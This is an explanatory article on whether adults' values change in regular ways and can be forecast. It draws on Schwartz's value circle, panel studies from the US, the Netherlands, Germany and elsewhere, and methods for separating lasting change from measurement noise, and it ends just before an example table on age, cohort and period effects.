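# Do people's values change in regular ways, and can a person's future values be predicted?

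## What values are, how change in them is measured, and what a good forecast would be

In psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as security, freedom or the welfare of others, that a person treats as a guiding principle in many situations. People rank these goals differently, and a person's ranking may change over their lifetime. Psychologists and sociologists have tracked such changes with repeated surveys, and philosophers have asked whether people can know in advance what they will come to care about. Researchers disagree about how much adults' values change, whether they tend to change in the same direction, whether some new values are impossible to foresee, and whether people always have a settled preference that a forecaster could discover.

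Suppose Ada fills in the same questionnaire about her values at 20, 40 and 60. At 20 she puts excitement near the top and security near the bottom, and by 60 she has swapped them. This change might be orderly if most people make the same swap, if her growing wish for security and her fading taste for excitement are parts of a single change, or if she looks back and thinks she was right to change. If someone had predicted when she was 40 how she would answer at 60, the quality of the prediction would depend on how close it came and how close a simple guess would have come.

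### Values, attitudes, preferences and traits

Most researchers now use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003) defines them as desirable goals that apply across situations and differ in importance. Someone who values honesty values it at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude is about something more specific, such as a tax or a political party. A person's values also form a ranking, and Schwartz thinks the ranking is what guides action, because most choices serve some goals and work against others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but leave a person with less pleasure, novelty and independence.

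Researchers who track changes in values need to distinguish values from attitudes. Schwartz uses the example of Ronald Inglehart's popular four-item survey measure. It sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and post-materialists, who put self-expression first. One of the items is "fighting rising prices". When researchers replaced it with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. High inflation raised the number under the original wording, and high unemployment raised it under the new one. A researcher who relied on such items could report a change in values when only prices or unemployment had changed.

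A preference is narrower still. It ranks particular options, such as one job over another or surgery over medication, and it can reverse when the options or the facts change, even if the person's underlying values do not. A personality trait describes how a person tends to behave, whereas a value is something they think is worth pursuing. Schwartz notes in *Basic Human Values* that people who value creativity are not necessarily creative. People can also conform without valuing conformity. Evidence that personality changes with age is therefore only indirect evidence about values.

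### Schwartz's ten values and the questionnaire

Schwartz derived ten basic values from the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated social life and the survival needs of groups.

| Value | Central goal | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
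| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for self and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
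| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so universalism, at the bottom, is next to self-direction, at the top. Neighbouring values have similar motives and are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz reports finding this structure in samples from 67 nations. No one can prove that the list of ten is complete, but when researchers in 18 countries added items they thought were missing, the additions fit within the existing ten values. A 2012 revision divided the ten into 19 narrower values.

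A small experiment in Israel shows why oppositions between values matter. Ninety students each chose how to split money with an unnamed member of their group. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice. Among students with the other three combinations of ratings, including those who rated both values high, between 35% and 43% did. A student's benevolence rating did little to predict the choice unless the power rating was also known.

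Schwartz and colleagues wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the ten values. Respondents read short descriptions of people and tick one of six boxes for each, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". For example, one portrait measures power by describing someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. The word "value" never appears, and the format suits children from about 11 and people with little schooling. The European Social Survey, which runs in many countries, used a version with 21 portraits until recently. A person's score on a value is the average of their answers to its portraits, usually two.

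Researchers then usually centre the scores, which means subtracting each person's own average across all the portraits. Suppose one man averages 5 out of 6 and scores 5 on security, while another averages 3 and scores 4. The first man's raw score is higher, but his centred score is lower (5 − 5 = 0, against 4 − 3 = +1), because only the second man rates security above his own average. Schwartz recommends centring because he holds that trade-offs between values drive behaviour, so researchers should measure how important each value is relative to the others.

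Centring makes a person's scores average zero, so if one value rises, another has to fall. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, point out that a person's overall average may be meaningful, and centring removes it. If a woman came to care more about every value by the same amount, her centred scores would not change.

### Three kinds of stability

With scores from the same people at two dates, researchers can check whether the group's average on a value rose or fell (mean-level change), whether people kept their rank in the group on that value (rank-order stability), and whether each person kept their own ordering of values (profile stability). The last two are correlations, which range from 1 for an unchanged order to −1 for a reversed one. They can differ completely, as these invented centred scores from two villages show.

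| Village | Person | Security at 20 | Benevolence at 20 | Stimulation at 20 | Security at 60 | Benevolence at 60 | Stimulation at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Ada | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| North | Ben | −1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| North | Cleo | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| South | Dov | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| South | Eva | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
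| South | Finn | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In North, average security rises by two points and everyone's ordering of the three values reverses, so profile stability is −1. Ada still cares least about security and Cleo most, so rank-order stability for security is 1. In South, average security doesn't change, and everyone still puts security first and stimulation last, so profile stability is 1. But Dov and Finn swap places on security, so its rank-order stability is −1. A researcher who looked only at averages would miss this change.

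Real data are less extreme, though individuals vary widely. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. Profile stability averaged 0.61, with individual figures ranging from −0.97 to 1.00. A study that follows the same people over time, as this one did, is called a panel study. A single survey comparing today's 60-year-olds with today's 20-year-olds can't separate the effects of growing older from cohort effects, the differences that come from when people were born.

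### Measurement error

A survey answer is an imperfect reading of what a person values. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, write the standard model as

answer = true position + error,

where the error covers such things as a misread question or the influence of an interviewer. Suppose Ada's true position on a portrait is 4 throughout her life and she ticks 5, then 3, then 4. She has not changed, and her answers have moved twice. Errors also add up when a researcher subtracts one answer from another. If each answer carries an independent error with variance σ², the difference between two answers from a perfectly stable person has variance 2σ².

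Measurement error also lowers correlations. If 60% of the variance in a set of answers reflects real differences between people and 40% is error, the correlation between two surveys will be only about 0.6 even if nobody changes. Scales with few items are affected most, because there are few answers to average over. The portraits have this problem too. In one sample of Israeli students, the coefficient for agreement among portraits of the same value (1 would be perfect) was 0.64 for security and 0.37 for tradition.

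In the Dutch panel, rank-order correlations averaged 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020. Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 was therefore present after one year, and few people can have substantially changed their priorities in that time. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives 0.83, a rough estimate of stability over the remaining eleven years with short-term fluctuation removed.

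Some of the variation in people's answers, however, is real but temporary change rather than error. Schaller (2026), in *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, analysed answers from 31,981 Americans over more than 13 years and found that average endorsement of conformity, power, achievement and benevolence peaks and dips twice a year. Consistency also depends on the question. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) put the same moral choices about patients to 404 people in repeated sessions and found that answers were less consistent where the choice involved more trade-offs.

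In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues split the variation in panel answers into stable differences between people, lasting change within people, and fluctuation, which combines measurement error with passing shifts. They argue that researchers have spent too long asking whether adults change, to which the answer is nearly always yes, and should ask how much. Two models of the individual underlie that dispute. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) call them the settled dispositions model, in which answers vary around a fixed baseline, and the active updating model, in which each change shifts the baseline from which the next answer starts.

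A change in the questionnaire can also look like a change in values. The European Social Survey switched to a shorter, 20-item scale in its 2025–26 round, and Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* that researchers cannot directly compare the old and new scores. When the team tested the scale, Ukrainian refugees in Germany asked the interviewers whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they were at present, so the team added the word "now" to the instructions.

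### What "coherent" might mean, and what there is to forecast

People who call value change orderly or coherent may mean any of three things. They may mean that most people's values move in the same direction as they age. They may mean that one person's changes fit together, so that when security rises, values near it on the circle, such as conformity, rise too, and values on the other side, such as stimulation, fall. Or they may mean that the person would endorse the changes on looking back. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a man who has been robbed may come to value safety more and adventure less, which fits the circle, while the people around him change in different ways and he wishes he had not changed.

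A person's centred scores must sum to zero, so changes in ten equally variable values will correlate at about −0.11 (−1/9) on average even if they are otherwise random. Changes therefore support the circle only if those in opposed values correlate more negatively than this and those in neighbouring values correlate positively.

A forecaster also has to choose between predicting Ada's future values and her reflective values. Her future values are what she will in fact value at 60, and a questionnaire on her sixtieth birthday can measure them as well as any questionnaire can. Her reflective values are what she would value if she were fully informed and had thought carefully, and they can't be checked just by waiting until she turns 60. If she came to care about status because her colleagues do, a forecaster who predicted this would be right about her future values and perhaps quite wrong about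 her reflective ones. Philosophers disagree about how to define reflective values, and even about whether each person has a single set of them.

### Scoring a forecast

For future values, a forecast deserves credit only for what it adds to a simple guess. Forecasting skill expresses this as

skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error).

A forecast scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it does as well as the baseline, and below 0 if it does worse. The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose Ada's centred security score was −1.5 at age 20 and 0 at 40, and at 40 someone forecasts that it will be +0.3 at 60. Her actual score at 60 is +0.5, so the forecast misses by 0.2.

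| Baseline | Its guess for Ada at 60 | Its error | Skill of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | +0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| No change since 40 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Average of her past answers | −0.75 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| Age trend (her score at 40 plus the usual rise of 0.2) | +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

The same forecast can look excellent or modest depending on the forecast it is compared with. Its skill score also depends on the error measure. With squared errors, its skill against "no change" would be 0.84 instead of 0.60. In practice, researchers average the errors over many people before dividing, because a forecast for one person can be accurate by luck.

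The average of past answers did badly here because Ada really changed. For a stable person it predicts much better than "no change", because errors partly cancel in an average. If her true position never moves, guessing that her next answer will repeat her last one gives an expected squared error of 2σ². Guessing the average of her last three answers gives σ² + σ²/3, or about 1.33σ². That is a skill of one third against "no change", without any insight into how people develop. Even a forecaster who knew her true position could not get below σ², the error in her next answer, so in this case skill against "no change" can never exceed one half. A model that beats "no change" may do so only by reducing the effect of noise. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a 2026 conference paper, applies a related test to British panel data. On several questions, allowing for systematic change did little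 to improve predictions of answers held back from the model.

### Why a group is easier to forecast than one of its members

Suppose that security rises by 0.2 on average between 40 and 60, and that individual changes scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 0.8. In a group of 1,000 the scatter mostly cancels. The standard error of the average is 0.8 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.025, so a forecaster who knows the trend will nearly always get the group's average change right to within 0.05. For Ada alone, the range that covers 95% of cases runs from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 1.8. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 40% of people will move against the trend. (The cancelling works only for influences that differ from person to person. A war or a depression can push everybody the same way and upset the forecast for the group too.)

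This scatter does not seem to shrink with age, at least for personality traits. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pooled 80 years of data to answer a basic question*, describes an analysis of 362 studies and nearly 400,000 people in which the average personality matured from childhood to old age while the spread between people stayed about the same. If the same is true of values, the average for 60-year-olds will predict Ada's values at 60 no better than the average for 20-year-olds predicted her values at 20.

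An average also doesn't show whose values changed. Keskintürk and colleagues calculate average change as the share of people who changed, multiplied by the size of their changes and by the balance between rises and falls. An average rise of 0.2 could come from everyone rising by 0.2 (1 × 0.2 × 1), from a tenth of people rising by 2 while the rest stay the same (0.1 × 2 × 1), or from 60% rising by 1 and 40% falling by 1 (1 × 1 × 0.2). These patterns call for different forecasts about Ada. Using simulations and real surveys, Keskintürk and colleagues found that panel data can narrow down which patterns are plausible. Reliably identifying the individuals who changed is possible only under very narrow conditions. With a handful of noisy answers from each person, it may be hard to say whether Ada changed between 20 and 40, let alone what she will value at 60.

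## The view that adult values are largely settled

Many sociologists think that people form their basic outlook when they are young and then keep it. On this view, if a woman's survey answer differs from her previous one, the most likely reasons are a passing mood, a recent news story or a misread question, and her next answer will probably be closer to her usual one. If this is right, a forecaster should spend less effort predicting how her values will change and more on measuring the values she already has.

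*Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) describes how political values might settle early. Children and teenagers pick up loyalties from family and friends. By early adulthood they know roughly which side they are on, and they choose news and friends to match. A woman who moves to a liberal city and makes liberal friends may have moved there because she was already liberal.

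### The impressionable years

The best-known form of this view, the impressionable-years hypothesis, holds that people are very open to changing their attitudes in late adolescence and early adulthood, but that this openness drops steeply soon afterwards and stays low for the rest of life. A rival, the increasing-persistence hypothesis, holds that people gradually become more resistant to change throughout their lives. If the first hypothesis is right, a forecast of someone's values made when they are 30 should be about as reliable as one made when they are 50, whereas under the second, forecasts should keep improving with age.

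In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin (1989) tested the impressionable-years hypothesis and the idea that attitudes harden gradually with age. They used American election surveys that had questioned the same people repeatedly in 1956–60, 1972–76 and 1980, and statistical models that separated real changes in political attitudes from unreliable answers. The results supported the impressionable-years hypothesis and went against gradual hardening. People aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers over time, but Krosnick and Alwin attributed this to more random error, not more attitude change. Later research has found that people become easier to persuade again in late adulthood, so there is better evidence that openness to change drops steeply early on than that it stays low for life.

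### How a society can change when its members don't

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Such a shift may come partly from people changing their minds, but opinion can also shift because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Sociologists call this cohort replacement.

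Suppose 30% of people born before 1950 hold some view, 70% of people born later hold it, and nobody ever changes their mind. When the older group shrinks from half the adult population to a quarter, support rises from 50% to 60%. A forecaster could predict this rise from birth and death records alone, while correctly predicting no change for any individual.

### Two equations and a three-wave test

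To find out which process is more common, Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wrote each model of the individual as an equation. The active updating model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

and the settled dispositions model is

yₜ = U + vₜ

where yₜ is a person's answer in survey t, vₜ is whatever has influenced that answer since the last survey, and U is a baseline that the person had before the study began. Suppose a man doubts that working mothers can be close to their children, and then he gets to know several who are. Under active updating, his softer answer becomes the starting point for his next one. Under settled dispositions, the experience may affect one answer, but afterwards he returns to U.

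Three surveys are the minimum for telling the models apart. Suppose he answers 2 in the first survey and 4 in the second. If every change lasts, the best guess for the third is 4. The second answer already includes everything that the first could add. If his baseline is fixed, 2 and 4 are equally good readings of it, and the best guess is their average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

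expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

The weight φ (phi) is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. A φ of 0.5 means that the older answer is as informative as the newer one, as expected with a fixed baseline. A φ of 1 means that the older answer adds nothing once the newer one is known, as expected with pure updating. The number β measures how well the two answers together predict the third. It would be 0 if people answered at random and close to 1 if they were very consistent. The constant α accounts for any change in the average.

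### What the American surveys showed

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the 183, about 40%, there was no reason to prefer a φ estimated from the data over one fixed at 0.5. So for most questions, a person's answer from two years earlier predicted their present answer little or no better than their answer from four years earlier.

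One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Its φ was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the questions. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched answers between the first and second surveys. If all these switches were temporary, about half, or 129 people, should have repeated their new answer in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

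That count is probably too low. If the 110 people who switched back were all temporary switchers, about 110 other temporary switchers should have repeated their new answer by chance. This leaves 37 lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's own count, lasting change did not exceed 5% on any question, and doubling their figures would still leave it uncommon over two years.

The results by age only partly fit the impressionable-years hypothesis. Of the 108 questions with some sign of updating, 22 showed a consistent difference between younger and older people. On most of these, younger people updated more, and on several, including general political views and whether most people can be trusted, the evidence of updating disappeared after age 30. But older people updated more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people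 may not think about until they have to. The survey also excluded people under 18, so any view formed by then would look settled from the start.

Some changes did last. Habits such as going to church or to a bar showed more updating than private opinions did. People who start going make friends there, which gives them a reason to keep going. Answers on gay rights also changed durably while political leaders were changing their own positions, but most of the shift in opinion on marijuana seems to have come from cohort replacement. Confidence in the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the panel where a new president took office between the first two surveys, and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely under Barack Obama. With a new president to judge, people may have changed their answers without changing their standards.

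The method can overstate or understate how settled people are. Random error in the answers pushes φ towards 0.5, which can make people look more settled than they are. If everyone moves one point in the same direction, α absorbs the movement and φ stays the same. But a few people who make large, lasting changes can raise φ even if nobody else changes. The questions mostly cover attitudes and habits. Broad goals should change less readily than opinions about particular issues, so settled attitudes are some indirect evidence for settled values.

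In 2021, Vaisey and Kiley reanalysed the same 183 questions with a different method. They analysed the three panels separately, which gave them 536 data sets, and judged each model by how well it fitted all three answers, not just the last. If baselines are fixed, each of a person's three answers is equally likely to differ from the other two, but if changes last, the first or last answer is more likely to differ than the middle one. A settled model fitted best in 71% of the data sets and an updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Sixty-nine questions fitted the settled model best in all three panels, and only three fitted the updating model best in all three: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because getting or giving up a gun is usually a lasting change.

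The 71% is a share of data sets, not of people. Someone counts as "settled" even if their answers swing widely, as long as they swing around a fixed baseline. Vaisey and Kiley also could not rule out lasting changes too rare to show up in their samples, or changes that would have happened under different circumstances.

### What each model means for a forecaster

Suppose the settled model is right and, as in the earlier example, answers are 60% stable differences and 40% noise, so that two surveys correlate at 0.6. One past answer then explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in the next. With the average of n past answers, the share explained is

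0.6² ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/n)

| Past answers averaged | Variance explained in the next answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 56% |
| No limit | 60% |

No forecaster can exceed 60% without predicting the noise. A forecast for twenty years ahead is as accurate as one for next year.

Nearly all of this advice is wrong under pure updating, where the latest answer is the best guide and averaging it with older ones makes the forecast worse. If each period's change has variance σ², forecasting the next answer from the latest one gives an expected squared error of σ², while using the average of the last three gives about 1.56σ². If changes are independent and equally variable, the error variance grows to hσ² after h periods, so a forecast four times as far ahead has twice the typical error. Years of past answers therefore improve a forecast a lot if the person is settled, but very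 little if the person is updating.

### Dutch values over twelve years

The Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues analysed gives more direct evidence, because its members rated broad goals such as freedom and national security. The median profile stability was 0.70. The average was lower, at 0.61, because a minority of members changed their ordering of values drastically. The youngest generation was the least stable on both measures.

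| Generation | Born | People | Profile stability | Average rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Generation | 1925–45 | 285 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Baby boomers | 1946–64 | 865 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Generation X | 1965–79 | 343 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Millennials | 1980–92 | 106 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The millennials were about 21 on average when the study began, and their average scores also changed more than those of the older generations. This roughly fits the impressionable-years hypothesis, although the group was small. Self-direction was the most stable value in the whole sample but one of the least stable among millennials. The oldest group was slightly less stable than the baby boomers. That difference could be chance, but Leijen and colleagues suggest that it might also reflect thoughts of death or less reliable answers. Krosnick and Alwin's findings about measurement error would favour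 less reliable answers as the explanation.

The pattern for hedonism seems to fit cohort replacement. Each younger generation valued pleasure more than the one before, but no generation's average changed significantly during the twelve years. Leijen and colleagues conclude that differences in adults' values come mainly from generation, with some change as people age, chiefly among the young. But their sample included only the 24% of the original group who had answered all seven surveys, and these people were older and slightly better educated than the rest. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu used answers from 10,860 members of the same panel, aged 25 to 70, and found few cohort differences. The Dutch evidence that adult values are stable is therefore stronger than the evidence that generation explains why old and young differ.

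A simple calculation shows how little true change might lie behind the panel's rank-order correlations, which averaged 0.532 after one year and 0.441 after twelve. Suppose that error is constant and true positions drift at a steady rate. Then

correlation after k years = r × sᵏ

where r is the share of variance that isn't error or short-lived fluctuation, and s is the stability of true positions over one year. The ratio of the two correlations is s¹¹, or 0.829, so s is about 0.98 and r about 0.54. Over twelve years, true stability is then s¹², or about 0.81. This is an illustration and not an estimate, because drift is probably faster in youth and slower later. It does fit the surveys in between fairly well. For a gap of three years the formula gives 0.51, and the observed correlations were about 0.53.

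A stability of 0.81 is high but still allows a fair amount of change. If the spread between people stays the same, individual changes over the twelve years would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 times that spread. Slow drift is also hard to detect in a short study. If values drifted at this rate, Kiley and Vaisey's test, run over four years with surveys two years apart, would give a φ of about 0.53, barely distinguishable from a fixed baseline. Yet if the same drift continued for forty years, the correlation between people's true positions at 20 and at 60 would be only about 0.5.

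### The objection from longer panels

In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Philipp Lersch argued that the case for settled adult values relied too heavily on short studies. Lersch used 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, some of which ran for as long as 36 years. Lersch also thought that settled dispositions and active updating were not the only possibilities. For example, a childhood experience may affect someone's views on family life only when they have children decades later, and the updating model doesn't allow for such a delay.

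Lersch's alternative, the life course adaption model, gives each person a starting position and a personal rate of change:

answer = starting position + (personal rate of change × years) + fluctuation

A forecaster who accepts the trajectory model should estimate a person's trend and extend it, rather than average all their past answers or repeat the latest one. The trajectory model performed best on 297 of the 428 measures, the settled model on 112, and the updating model on none. The other 19 were inconclusive.

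Edelmann and colleagues, who include Kiley and Vaisey, argue that this finding is close to the American result, even though it looks like a reversal. Both sides had sorted questions by whether there was any detectable change, and long studies with many participants can detect very small changes. They report that people in Lersch's data changed by only about 0.07 standard deviations on average over ten years. If rises and falls partly cancel in that average, individuals may have changed more. Lersch also describes the lasting changes as small compared with the stable differences between people.

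To measure the amount of change instead, Edelmann and colleagues fitted Lersch's model to 609 questions from seven panels in the same five countries and calculated

ω = V(C) ÷ (V(C) + V(D))

where V(C) is the share of variance due to lasting change during the study and V(D) is the share due to stable differences between people. The ratio leaves out fluctuation. The median ω was 9.4%, half of the questions fell between 5.3% and 13.9%, and the highest figure was 26%. Questions about life satisfaction and personal finances tended to show more change, and questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties showed very little.

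Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55% to 70% of the total variance, fluctuation for 22% to 37%, and lasting change for only 3% to 8%. Within these studies, knowing every person's true trend as well as their typical position would therefore have explained only a few percentage points more of the variance than knowing their typical position alone. That fits the British result in *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, where allowing for change often hardly improved predictions.

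These figures strongly support the claim that adults' positions are fairly stable over a decade or so, but they are weaker evidence that those positions formed in youth. The effects of everything that happened to a person before the first interview count as stable differences. If a woman joins a panel at 60, V(D) includes the effects of forty years of adult experience. When Edelmann and colleagues compared shorter and longer stretches of answers to the same question, ω was usually higher over the longer stretch, so over a whole adult life it could be well above 9.4%.

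Keskintürk points out that people might stay the same because their outlook hardened early, or because their jobs, marriages and friends stay the same and keep their views in place. A small amount of change is compatible with both explanations, but they would lead to different forecasts for someone about to divorce or emigrate. Keskintürk therefore looked at what happens after major life transitions, and found no substantial effect on political views. College may also help to fix people's views. On more than 80% of the 183 American questions, lasting change made up a smaller share for college graduates than for other people. But graduates also differ from non-graduates in age and social class, so the comparison can't show that college is the cause.

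Trajectory models also have a weakness, since they assume that each person changes in a straight line. In a later version of their paper, Edelmann and colleagues acknowledge that it is especially unclear how to weigh change against initial differences when change is not linear. Suppose Ada's security score is 0 from age 40 to 44, jumps to 1 at 45, and stays there. A straight line fitted to her answers from 40 to 49 would predict a score of about 2.7 at 59, although her score hasn't changed since the jump. (Lersch's model would pull her line towards the average person's, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it.) Suppose instead that her score rises to 1 at 43 and falls back to 0 at 47. The best straight line through those ten years is flat, so a researcher using the model would count four years of caring more about security as fluctuation.

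## The view that values develop in a common direction with age

A common belief is that people grow more conservative as they get older. Many developmental psychologists defend a broader version of this idea, that most people gradually come to care less about excitement, independence, success and status, and more about safety, tradition and the welfare of others. On Schwartz's circle, the average person would move from openness to change towards conservation, and from self-enhancement towards self-transcendence.

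Such a trend is compatible with much of the evidence for settled values, because rank-order stability stays high when everyone's score rises together. A forecaster could then predict Ada's values at 60 by adding the usual change to her scores at 40.

Surveys that compare people of different ages usually find the expected pattern. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, studied 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75. The older ones put more weight on self-transcendence and conservation, and the younger ones on self-enhancement and openness. Gouveia, Vione and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of value change during the life span*, studied 36,845 Brazilians aged 12 to 65 and also found substantial age differences, some of which followed a curve. These differences between age groups are not yet evidence that anyone's values have changed.

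### Why ageing might change values

*Normative value change across the human life cycle* (Dobewall, Tormos and Vauclair, 2017) summarises Schwartz's explanation, which starts with social roles. Young adults have to find work and start families, and ambition and openness help them do so. By middle age they have something to lose, so preserving it matters more. Retirement then removes many of the occasions for ambition. Physical ageing contributes to the same changes, because people whose strength and mental speed are declining have reason to prefer safe, predictable surroundings and find it harder to win approval through demanding work. Neither process obviously explains why surveys often find that older people care more about others' welfare.

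Shorter time horizons might explain why values develop in a common direction with age. According to socioemotional selectivity theory, people who sense that their time is limited turn from personal goals, such as a career, to close and rewarding relationships. The theory most naturally predicts a rise in benevolence, which concerns people one knows, and is less informative about universalism, which concerns everybody.

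In the neo-socioanalytic model from personality research, adults mature, becoming more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable as they commit themselves to jobs, partners and communities. "Mature" here means able to function in society and contribute to it, not morally better. Agreeable people tend to value universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition, and to care less about power, so values might mature along with traits. But conscientious people also tend to value achievement, which is supposed to decline with age. The model also includes a "plasticity principle", that the environment can change people at any age. This makes the model compatible with almost any result, so evidence that values change in adulthood does little to confirm that people mature.

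### Studies that follow the same people

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 young Italians from about age 20 to 28, surveying them every four years. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, so people's positions relative to one another became more stable as they approached 30. For three quarters of them, the correlation between their earlier and later rankings of their own values was above 0.45 in the first interval and 0.61 in the second. On average, conservation and self-transcendence rose and achievement fell, as the developmental view predicts, but power also rose and openness did not change. Later researchers disagree about how large the changes were. Dobewall and colleagues write that conservation increased strongly, while Thalmayer, Saucier and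 colleagues (2019), in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, mention only a small rise in conformity and otherwise substantial stability.

The New Zealand study lasted three years, and its participants' priorities were highly stable. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's review reports that average ratings of all four value groups fell. Conservation fell fastest among the oldest, although older people rated it higher than younger people did. The ratings were not centred, so people may just have chosen lower numbers on later surveys. The results still show that one cannot infer the direction of change from differences between age groups.

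*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two German panels that cover much longer periods. The first consisted of 242 highly educated peace activists, surveyed six times between 1999 and 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. The second consisted of 7,833 people from the general population, surveyed from 1990 to 2016, whose average age was about 21 at the start and 45 at the end. Only 22% of this second group gave answers spanning the whole period.

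The Dutch panel that Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed has a wider age range, and its members answered an average of 3.1 times over 11 years. The table shows the results of the three panels as the average change per decade in standard deviations. The German figures come from dividing the estimated change by the spread of scores in the first survey.

| Panel | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Openness to change | Self-enhancement |
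|---|---|---|---|---|
| German activists | +0.21 | +0.11 | No net change | −0.08 |
| German population, no higher education | +0.22 | +0.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| German population, higher education | +0.24 | +0.12 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| Dutch population | Conformity: no clear change | Universalism: +0.21; benevolence: no clear change | Stimulation: −0.15; self-direction: no clear change | Achievement: −0.15 |

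Most of the changes go in the predicted direction, by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations per decade. A rise of 0.2 would move an average person from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 58th. Thalmayer and colleagues found a similar rate in the United States, where they surveyed 864 adults up to four times, a year apart. Agreement with statements that put self-interest first fell by 0.19 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, an average person would take about 52 years to move by one standard deviation.

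But the labels in the table cover different questions. In the German population survey, "conservation" measures how important people consider a happy partnership and having children. A rise between ages 21 and 45 is unsurprising and may have little to do with tradition or public order. The activists answered questions about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, so their rise in conservation is better evidence, although they are an unusual group. The Dutch scales cover only seven of the ten values, leaving out security, tradition and power. (Leijen and colleagues found that security rose in the same panel, in every generation except the oldest.) One of the seven, hedonism, is measured by a single item, "a comfortable life", and rose slightly, by 0.08 per decade.

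Change was also uneven over the lifespan. In the German population, it was fastest between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties and had mostly levelled off by the late forties. The activists' openness fell during their thirties and then returned to its starting level. In the Netherlands, people who joined the panel before 50 moved towards more socially focused values, as their benevolence and conformity rose and their stimulation and achievement fell. Among older members, benevolence and conformity declined, while stimulation and achievement levelled off. The only values that kept rising at all ages were universalism and, among women, hedonism.

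The timing of these changes fits new roles better than physical ageing or shorter time horizons. Values changed most in early adulthood, when people start careers and families. New roles may also explain why self-enhancement declined later for Germans with higher education, who tend to take up full-time work and have children later. Physical ageing and shorter time horizons should have their strongest effects late in life, but by then most of the Dutch trends had stopped, and benevolence, which a shorter time horizon should strengthen, was falling. The studies did not test these explanations directly, because they did not compare people of the same age whose roles, health or sense of time differed.

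### Age, birth cohort and historical period

Even a panel that follows the same people cannot show on its own that ageing caused their values to change. While they grew older, the world changed as well. Researchers would like to separate the effects of age, of birth cohort and of the historical period in which a survey takes place, but each follows from the other two:

birth year = survey year − age

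Suppose researchers measure security in 2000 and 2020 and obtain these average scores.

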